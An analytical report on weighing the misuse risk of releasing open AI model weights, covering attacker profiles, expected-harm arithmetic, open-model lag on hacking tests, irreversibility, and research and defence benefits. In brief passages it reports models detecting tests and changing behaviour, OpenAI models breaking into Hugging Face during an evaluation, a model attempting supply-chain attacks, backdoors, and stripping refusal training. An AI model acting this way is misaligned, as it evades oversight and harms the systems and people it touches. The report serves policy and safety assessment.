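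Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes. Five of the attributes have five levels and the sixth has four. That allows 12,500 combinations, so an assessor has to select a few that matter. The table describes two attackers this way, and they roughly match the amateurs and the ransomware crews in the cyber study.

| Attribute | Novice | Skilled crew |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Basic: writes prompts for existing services | Expert: can retrain a model's weights |
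| Prior domain knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Skilled: can carry out an attack and fix problems alone |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: works alone | Group: 4 to 12 people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure | General: an ordinary computer and public software | Dedicated: servers under the crew's own control |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
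| Time horizon | A day to a week | One to six months |

Each attribute affects a different part of the estimate. Technical sophistication, infrastructure and money determine whether the attacker can run an open model. This novice would need someone else to modify and host a large one. Domain knowledge affects how much the model helps, since an expert may need little help and a complete beginner may be unable to use the model. Organisational capacity affects the number and size of attacks. Time horizon determines how long a safeguard must delay the attacker before they give up.

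The profile should also guide the capability tests. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five tries or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how long the attacker can keep trying and what each try costs. Zhang's scheme comes from a master's project and does not estimate how many attackers of each kind exist. But it makes clear that two companies reporting on "cyber misuse" are describing different risks if one tests for the novice and the other for the crew.

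### A worked example

The following figures are invented. There are 1,000 attackers a year, and each makes one attempt. Of those attempts, 1% succeed without help from the new model, and 3% would succeed with its full help. Each success costs $2 million. Despite its safeguards, a closed version would give full help to 10% of attackers, while 60% could use an open version.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year |
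|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | $20 million |
| New model, closed | 1% + 10% × 2 points = 1.2% | $24 million |
| New model, open | 1% + 60% × 2 points = 2.2% | $44 million |
| Existing open model only | 1% + 60% × 1.5 points = 1.9% | $38 million |

In the last row, attackers already have a slightly weaker open model, which raises the chance of success to 2.5% for the same 60%. The new open release adds $24 million a year compared with no model, $20 million compared with the closed version, and $6 million compared with the existing open model.

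An assessor cannot pick whichever of these is most convenient. The $20 million figure assumes that no open model exists yet. If one does, keeping the new model closed prevents much less harm, because attackers who can't evade its safeguards but can run an open model will use the existing one. Suppose the 10% who could evade the closed model's safeguards are among the 60% who can run an open model. With the new model closed, 40% of attackers have a 1% chance of success, 50% have a 2.5% chance and 10% have a 3% chance. The expected harm is $39 million, so publishing the weights adds $5 million.

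### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help. In the table, all other inputs keep their original values, and 60% of attackers can still use the existing open model.

| Change | Added harm over no model | Over the closed version | Over the existing open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| Twice as many attackers throughout, or twice the loss per success | $48 million | $40 million | $12 million |
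| Unaided success is 0.5%, not 1% | $30 million | $25 million | $6 million |
| Success with the new model is 4%, not 3% | $36 million | $30 million | $18 million |
| Success with the existing open model is 2%, not 2.5% | $24 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| The closed version's safeguards let 30% get help, not 10% | $24 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| Only 30% can use the new open model | $12 million | $8 million | $3 million |
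| 90% can use the new open model | $36 million | $32 million | $18 million |
| The release draws in 200 more attackers, who all use it | $36 million | $32 million | $18 million |

The number of attackers and the loss per success scale every figure equally, so they do not change which option is safest. They matter a great deal, however, if the assessor must compare the total with a fixed limit or with the benefits of release.

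When a new model is compared with the existing open model, the estimate of added harm depends mostly on the small gap between two uncertain figures, the chances that misuse succeeds with each model. If the existing model's chance is 2.5%, raising the new model's from 3% to 4% triples the added harm. Testing both models on the same tasks, with equal effort to bring out their abilities, would therefore provide the most useful evidence, and better crime statistics would help less.

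The share of attackers who can use a model can matter as much as the model's ability. Suppose the new model gives attackers the same 2.5% chance of success as the existing one but runs on cheaper machines, so 90% of attackers can use it instead of 60%. It would add $9 million a year in harm, more than the better model in the original example, but a comparison of test scores would show no added risk.

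People drawn in by the release also have a large effect, because their attacks would not have happened without it. In the example, 200 newcomers add $12 million in harm, twice what the release adds through existing attackers. The number of newcomers is probably the hardest input to estimate. In the cyber study, the human experts disagreed about whether AI would bring new crews into ransomware. Some pointed out that the main barrier is not technical, since one ransomware group demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners.

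Uncertainty can raise the expected harm. Suppose the new model's chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, so the average is still 3%. If it is 2%, attackers will keep using the existing model and the release adds nothing. If it is 4%, the release adds $18 million. The expected increase is therefore $9 million, compared with the original $6 million calculated from 3% alone. An assessor who enters only best guesses will miss this difference, which is a good reason to run a simulation even when the risk model is simple.

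### Common errors

Treating a test score as a probability of success greatly inflates the estimated harm. If an assessor replaced the 3% in the example with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81%, the expected harm after an open release would be $980 million instead of $44 million. A hacking test covers only a few stages of an attack, usually without a defender who notices and responds. The experts in the cyber study found it especially hard to infer from such tests whether AI would help criminals extract a ransom. That outcome depends on company policy and professional negotiators as well as on the attacker.

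Ratios between test scores are not reliable estimates of how much a model increases harm. Zhang describes a 2026 trial in which novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions roughly four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. This is good evidence that the models help with knowledge, but it does not imply that four times as many attempts to make a weapon would succeed, because a lack of laboratory skill or materials could still stop most of them.

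Counting safeguards twice, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Suppose an assessor tests the closed model with its refusals on, and therefore puts the chance of success with its help at 1.2% instead of 3%. The assessor then assumes that only 10% of attackers get help, because the refusals stop the rest. The closed model now appears to add $0.4 million a year instead of $4 million. To avoid this, the assessor should estimate the chance of success using a version that does not refuse, and account for the safeguards only in the share of attackers who get help.

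Using one average attacker understates the harm, as the opening example showed, and the error can be even larger when access and skill go together. Suppose the 1,000 attackers are 900 novices and 100 skilled crews. AI raises the novices' chance of success from 0.5% to 2% and the crews' from 5.5% to 12%. The averages are still 1% without help and 3% with it. If the new open model is so large that only the crews can run it, their successes rise from 5.5 to 12 a year, which adds $13 million in annual harm. An assessor who uses the averages will calculate that 10% of attackers gain two percentage points, which adds only $4 million a year.

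## Accounting for time and for releases that cannot be undone

The estimates so far cover a single year. Developers cannot recall open weights, so an assessor who finds that a release adds $20 million a year in expected harm still has to decide how many years to count. The time before a release also matters, because defenders can prepare while only closed models have a dangerous ability.

### How far open models trail closed ones

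The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the capability lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, such as breaking a code or finding a flaw in a website. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little security experience, and the hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

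The institute also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is seven months older and was not among the leaders in hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, which is outside the headline range.

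The open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt on the network with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. If repeated attempts help, a weaker model can therefore add more harm than we would expect from its score.

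AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. When a model stalls, nobody can tell from its score whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The tests cover only hacking, so an assessor can't reuse the result for biology.

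The US centre CAISI got similar results by a different method. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability score and each task has a difficulty score, and the difference between the two predicts the model's chance of solving the task. A 400-point rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 50% chance becomes about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of a closed model about six months older, and its hacking ability matched that of one about four months older.

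Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version of that software and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

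On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. But one of its ten attempts completed the whole attack, which no model had done before April 2026. Measured by its best attempt, Kimi K3 was less than four months behind the leading models.

July's comparison is already out of date. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. Open models have improved too. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%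 on ExploitBench. That is close to the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April.

GLM-5.3 looks further behind on a broader set of hacking tests, which Lee and Barry (2026) combined into one index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Similar indexes for general ability appear in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

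| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months; about 6 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
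| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon's Ergo | 64 days; 175 days |

These figures don't show a steadily closing gap. AISI's range narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. An assessor should use a range taken from tests of the ability being assessed.

Measuring the lag on release day also makes open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka's 64 days run from the first closed model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's score to the day Kimi's weights came out, November 4. By December 3 no open model had overtaken Kimi, so the best open model was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If the lag is 64 days at each release and a better open model comes out every 60 days, it ranges from 64 to 124 days and averages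 94.

### Why the tests may understate open models

CAISI switched off the closed models' filters but tested every model with its refusal training intact. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusal training and work on improving the model's performance.

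For hacking, the refusals probably made little difference, since GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. They would matter more in biology, where the model does block some questions. Leaving out further training may matter more than the refusals. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That training raised the ExploitBench score from about 24% to 54%, although different testers measured the two scores. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had much of what they needed to build a far better hacking model, if they also had Z.ai's data, skill and computing power. Few do, so the higher score belongs in the estimate for well-resourced attackers.

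Public tests can bias the result the other way, because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. ExploitBench is public, so its results could have this bias. On a private CAISI programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

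### Two waiting times

The capability lag is easy to confuse with replacement time, which is how long it takes for another open model of equal ability to appear. A developer would be confusing the two if they argued that a release can do only six months of harm because open models are six months behind.

| | Capability lag | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when | A closed model first has the ability | The open model under assessment comes out |
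| Ends when | An open model first has it | Another open model has it |
| Use in the estimate | How far defenders can prepare | How long to count the added harm |
| Recent examples | 4 to 7 months for hacking | About six weeks for GLM-5.2 |

The time by which an open model trails closed models can differ widely from the time until another open model matches it. GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by at least four months, but Kimi K3, which is better at hacking, came out about six weeks after GLM-5.2. The first open model with some rare ability might trail the closed models by a year and have no open rival for another two years.

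### Using the lag to prepare

The lag helps defenders only if they can use the closed model in the meantime. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic says that an open model, GLM-5.3, offered similar abilities about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

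A fix protects users only after they install it. Suppose that an open model will match a closed one after 150 days. Defenders get access to the closed model after 30 days, spend 60 days finding and fixing a flaw, and then wait 45 days for users to update. They finish 15 days before the open model catches up. If it catches up after 90 days instead, users are exposed for 45 days. At $200,000 in expected losses per day of exposure, the earlier date adds $9 million to expected losses.

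Fixes can also help attackers during those 45 days. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The assessor should therefore count the days until most users have updated, and allow more for organisations that update slowly. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

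It is hard to tell how much harm the head start prevented. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had come out with open weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible change. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but said he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack, but also that he had understated the turbulence to come by saying "fine".

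The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what an open release in April would have done, because by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months fixing flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had made those fixes. Serious attacks can also take more than a month to plan or to come to light.

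An assessor also cannot assume that the lag will stay the same. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat closed models' April jump in ability. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra in about March or April 2027. Defenders would be wise to plan for an earlier date, because preparing too early would do them much less harm than preparing too late.

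### Counting harm until a replacement arrives

If an equivalent open model would appear anyway, a release adds harm only until then:

*Added harm = added harm per year × years until an equivalent open model would have appeared*

A release that adds $20 million a year in expected harm counts as $10 million if an equivalent model would have followed within six months anyway. Recent waits have often been short. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. However, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

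Using the most likely wait for an equivalent model can understate the expected harm of a release, because rare long waits raise the average. Suppose a release adds $20 million of harm per year until an equivalent follows, with an 80% chance that one follows in three months and a 20% chance that none follows for four years. The most likely added harm is $5 million, but the average wait is one year, so the expected added harm is $20 million.

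The replacement must also be as useful for the misuse in question. A later model with a higher general score does not replace an earlier one for hacking if its developer filtered hacking data out of its training, or if it needs hardware that most attackers can't afford. The release may also shorten the wait for a replacement, because rivals can study the weights and build on them. In that case the release also brings forward the harm from the rivals' next models, which a discount for early replacement would leave out.

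The assessor should count harms and benefits over the same period. If users would have had an equally good open model in six months, the release adds only six months of benefits. Counting six months of harm against five years of benefits would make almost any release look good. Even when the replacement time is short, the total can still grow over successive releases.

### What a developer gives up by releasing

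A developer that releases weights openly also gives up the choice to wait. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and losing it is a disadvantage of an open release even if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a model's open release would bring $25 million a year in benefits, with a 90% chance of causing $2 million a year in harm and a 10% chance of causing $200 million a year. The expected harm is $21.8 million a year, so releasing now looks worthwhile, with an expected net benefit of $3.2 million a year, or $16 million over five years.

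Now suppose that the developer first holds a three-month trial that brings no benefit or harm but reveals which case is true. It then releases the model only in the good case, which nets $23 million a year for the remaining 4.75 years:

*0.9 × $23 million × 4.75 = about $98 million*

The expected net gain from waiting is about $82 million. Waiting avoids about $87 million in expected losses from the 10% chance that the model is unsafe, and gives up about $5 million in expected benefits from the 90% chance that it is safe.

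The gain depends on the release being irreversible, not just on the danger. If the developer could recall the weights, it could release the model at once, learn from its use which case holds, and withdraw it after three months in the bad case. That would net about $99 million, slightly more than the trial. An assessment that compares only expected yearly benefit and harm gives $3.2 million whether or not a recall is possible, so it leaves out a difference of about $83 million.

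A developer would learn less from a real trial than from this one. If it tests the model through its own service, outsiders can't fine-tune the weights freely, and criminals have reason to avoid a service that logs their requests. Three months is also a short time in which to observe rare events. Suppose the $200 million a year in the bad case comes from one billion-dollar attack every five years on average. The chance of seeing one in any three months is only about 5%. The developer can learn more by attacking its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, than by waiting for an incident.

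The same example shows what an imperfect trial is worth:

| What the developer does | Net value over five years |
|---|---|
| Releases now | $16 million |
| Holds a trial that reveals nothing, then releases | $15 million |
| Holds a trial that catches the bad case 5% of the time | $19 million |
| Holds a trial that catches it half the time | $57 million |
| Holds the same trial, but it also wrongly rejects a fifth of safe models | $37 million |
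| Holds a perfect trial | $98 million |

Even a poor trial is worth running here, because the bad case would cost far more than the delay. This doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, since each further three months costs about another $5 million in lost benefits if the model is safe, and later trials usually reveal less than earlier ones.

The case for waiting is weaker if another company is likely to release an equivalent model anyway. If it will do so in a year, only the first year's effects count. The net benefit is then $3.2 million from releasing now and about $15.5 million from running a perfect trial first, so the trial adds about $12 million instead of $82 million. If the equivalent model will arrive in three months, a trial adds nothing unless its findings lead the other company to hold back.

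### How the danger of old weights changes

People find better ways to use published weights over time, even though the weights themselves stay the same. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and by February 2025 researchers had published a set of 1,000 worked examples that could cheaply teach such a model to reason through problems at length. Nobody could have included that method in a test of Llama 3.1 on release day.

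Cheaper computing has a similar effect. One study measured hacking ability by the length of task that a model can complete, in hours of human work. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process ten million tokens instead of two million. That model is closed, but the same should hold for open models. As computing gets cheaper, novices may be able to afford token budgets in a few years that only rich attackers can afford today.

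Safeguards also weaken over time. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) expects today's best models to be trivial to jailbreak by 2035, and argues that some of their abilities, especially in biology, will be just as deadly then.

Defences also improve, and against hacking they may prevail. Once newer models have found the flaws that an old model can exploit, and users have installed the fixes, the old model can attack little except neglected systems. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen, however, becomes less dangerous only as fast as society gets better at controlling materials, detecting outbreaks and treating people.

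An assessor can allow for this by estimating each year's harm separately up to the replacement date. Suppose that a release adds $20 million of harm in its first year and that no equivalent appears for five years. If the yearly harm stays constant, the total is $100million. If better defences halve the harm each year, the total is about $39 million, and if better tools raise it by 20% each year, the total is about $149 million. The first-year figure is the same in all three cases, so the report should give the assumed trend for each type of misuse and the reason for it.

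## Estimating the gains from outside testing, research and defence

Outsiders can audit an open model, use it in safety research and run it to defend their own systems. This work can prevent harm, so an assessor has to estimate how much. Only work that people could not have done without the model's weights counts as a gain from the release. Much of the research on open models does not count, because researchers could have done it through the developer's service or with another open model.

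### What an auditor cannot do through a service

An AI audit is a structured evaluation that looks for risks in a system or checks whether it meets set requirements. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the value of an audit depends on the auditor's access. An auditor with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers. One with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the activity inside the network, and can fine-tune the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it.

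Black-box tests can find failures, but they provide weak evidence that there are none, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can compare the answers the chatbot gives to self-described conservatives and liberals, but the chatbot might still pander in conversations the auditor didn't test. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to predict users' politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier cannot tell conservatives from liberals, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently.

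White-box access also allows stronger attacks. An auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the model fail. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which can expose failures that nobody has found a prompt for. Some attacks developed on open models have worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Open weights can therefore help auditors find faults in closed models, but they can help criminals do the same.

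| Work | Ordinary service | Supervised access to the model's internals | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying prompts and test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that use gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reading or altering internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities | Only if the developer sells it | Yes | Yes |
| Examining training data and internal test results | No | Only if the developer shares them | No |
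| Keeping a private copy | No | No | Yes |

Auditors need more than open weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues also want them to see training data, code and the developer's test results, partly because researchers have found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models for science and society.

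Black-box tests are becoming less reliable for some risks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Researchers with the weights can try to suppress that detection. AISI's Model Transparency team tried this on GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. The team used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity and which an ordinary chat service would not allow. It tested the steered model in a scenario that gives it an opportunity for blackmail.

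Many audits don't need this much access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box audits work on any model, carry less risk than deeper access and reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor can measure how often a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price from its answers alone, but probably needs deeper access to find out whether a model is hiding an ability.

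The July 2026 letter supporting open weights, signed by 235 companies, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The concern is reasonable, but developers could address it without publishing the weights by giving auditors better access. Some signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

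### How much safety research depends on open weights

UK AISI reports that some safety research needs access to weights, including some of its Model Transparency team's work. This claim is somewhat more credible because the institute also warns that releasing dangerous models creates an irreversible risk. Its paper *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Neither statement quantifies the benefit.

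Research on DeepSeek's R1 gives a more concrete picture. In their review of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But three studies of R1 needed its weights to very different degrees:

- **Full weights:** Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes the first sparse autoencoders trained on the full R1, which has 671 billion weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, many of which people can interpret. Goodfire, an interpretability company, could not have trained one through an ordinary service.
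- **Small versions:** *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's output. One of its methods was activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The researchers needed weights, but not those of the full model.
- **Answers only:** *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts and could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on other models. A service that tolerated such prompts would have been enough for these tests.

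Only Goodfire's work required the full model's weights, but an assessor who just counted papers about R1 would give its release equal credit for all three.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models, is the closest thing to a count. A language model extracted the findings from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by ICLR, the machine-learning conference. Most came from measuring and comparing models without changing anything inside them, which researchers did with both open and closed models. A minority came from describing a pattern without such a comparison, or from altering something inside a model and recording the effect. Most findings of these two kinds involved open models.

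The catalogue suggests that open weights are very important for experiments on a model's internals, and much less important for the larger body of research that compares models from the outside. However, it covers AI research in general, so it cannot show what share of safety research needs weights, and it draws on only the roughly 15% of papers that a scoring system ranked as most relevant.

Some studies examine both models' answers and their internal activity. *aiXamine* (2026) mainly compares models' safety by their answers, but it also uses the internal activity of open models to check its explanation of the results. Without access to weights, the study would have been weaker but still possible, so an assessor should credit open weights with only part of its value.

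The value of a release to researchers also depends on what they could already study. Goodfire's early experiments suggested that R1, which reasons at length before answering, is qualitatively different from models that don't, so its release gave researchers something new to study. They will probably learn less from a fifth open model of the same type, even if they write as many papers about it.

### Do researchers need the largest models?

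A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 essay about open weights objected that safety researchers had barely used the full R1 or DeepSeek's V3 and had mostly worked with smaller models, such as an 8-billion-weight version distilled from R1. If so, developers could keep their largest models closed with little loss to research. The commenter added that small models will become dangerous later than large ones, and that removing biology from small models' training data is cheaper.

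Greenblatt replied that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and he expected them to move to somewhat larger models. He noted that models of that size could come quite close to the frontier. He expected large open models to become more useful to safety research as the tools for studying them improved. But he agreed that the question was very uncertain, and thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter.

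Later evidence partly supports the objection. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) studied 23 open models with up to 235 billion weights, but 17 of them had 32 billion or fewer. Goodfire acknowledges in its notes to *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* that most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so it also published a database of the text examples that most strongly activate each feature, which people can study without running the model.

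Greenblatt was right that the tools would improve. Goodfire has since studied Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open model, by recording its internal activity on 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. The recording would have taken nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, but would take about 28 hours at 30,000 tokens per second. Goodfire reached practical speeds with open-source software that spreads the work over many chips. AISI has also run a safety experiment on a large open model, GLM-5.

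Small models are also imperfect substitutes for large ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that safety got worse with size in four families of open models, including Qwen and Llama, but improved with size in Google's Gemma family. A researcher who tested only the smallest model in a family could therefore misjudge how safe the largest is.

Large open models contribute to safety research, but few groups have the money and skill to study them. This makes supervised access more practical, because a developer could arrange it for a few dozen teams much more easily than for thousands of students. Students need weights they can download, but they can learn a lot from smaller models. The research case for opening the largest models is therefore weaker than the case for opening small ones. The case for opening the largest models is strongest where developers refuse to give outsiders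 proper access or would exclude their critics.

### Accidents: more testers, slower repairs

Open weights let more people look for the faults that cause accidents, but they also create new faults and make repairs slower. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards, as the experiments on refusals showed. Tse and colleagues note that flaws spread to applications whose operators may never adopt a correction. Someone who has fine-tuned the faulty version may also have to repeat the work on the corrected one.

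More people also modify and share open models. Casper and colleagues point out that each of them could introduce harmful behaviour, such as a hidden backdoor, and that long chains of changes make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm.

An example with invented figures shows how these effects work against each other. Suppose that a fault causes $100,000 of harm a day across all users. If the model is closed, outsiders take 60 days to find the fault and the developer fixes it for every user two days later, so the total harm is $6.2 million.

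An open model has more testers, and they find the fault after 20 days. Most users install the correction 15 days later, but some never do and keep using the faulty version for another 400 days.

| Users who never install the correction | Total harm, open model | Total harm, closed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.5 million | $6.2 million |
| 5% | $5.4 million | $6.2 million |
| 7% | $6.2 million | $6.2 million |
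| 20% | $11.2 million | $6.2 million |

Finding the fault 40 days sooner is not enough to make the open model safer if more than about 7% of users never update. The assessor should therefore look for evidence of how many people still run old versions, as well as how many testers a model attracts. Hosting companies could provide some of this evidence, but nobody can count private copies.

Comparisons between existing open and closed models do not isolate the effect of openness. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ greatly in how safely they behave as autonomous agents, and that open models did worst. This may be because their developers did less safety training, in which case the same models would behave just as badly if they were available only through a hosted service.

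### Defenders who run their own models

The best-known case of defence with an open model comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After an AI system there flagged the intrusion, staff first tried using leading closed models, through commercial services, to work out what the attackers had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the requests contained real attack commands and that the providers' safeguards, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them.

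Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or credentials left its systems. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The attack came from OpenAI models, which had broken in during an evaluation.

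GLM-5.2 clearly helped, but most of the time saved should not count as a gain from its release, because the comparison of hours with days is between working with and without AI. To measure what the release added, an assessor would have to compare GLM-5.2 with the best alternative, such as an older open model or a closed one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer less restricted models to vetted security professionals, so Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals by arranging access in advance. But only a model running on Hugging Face's own machines would have kept the data there.

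Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. This is plausible for defences that people can copy, such as detection tools or software patches. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. The experiment in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, which turned published Firefox fixes into attacks, supports his point about speed.

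In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) gives reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do overall. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI may add less to what they can do. But these arguments mainly support giving defenders wide access to AI, and Saxe wants that access to include closed models with monitoring. He also favours more open releases, but acknowledges that attackers can adapt open models to their own ends.

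Delangue and Papadatos may both be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has spare engineers and chips, while a hospital may have neither. An assessor should therefore divide defenders into types, as with attackers, and estimate how many of each type can run the model and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

### What selective access achieved for defenders

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, provides rare data on how much an advanced model helps defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American firms in the programme with Chinese technology firms, which could not join. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws and disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws. They took no longer than before to fix flaws.

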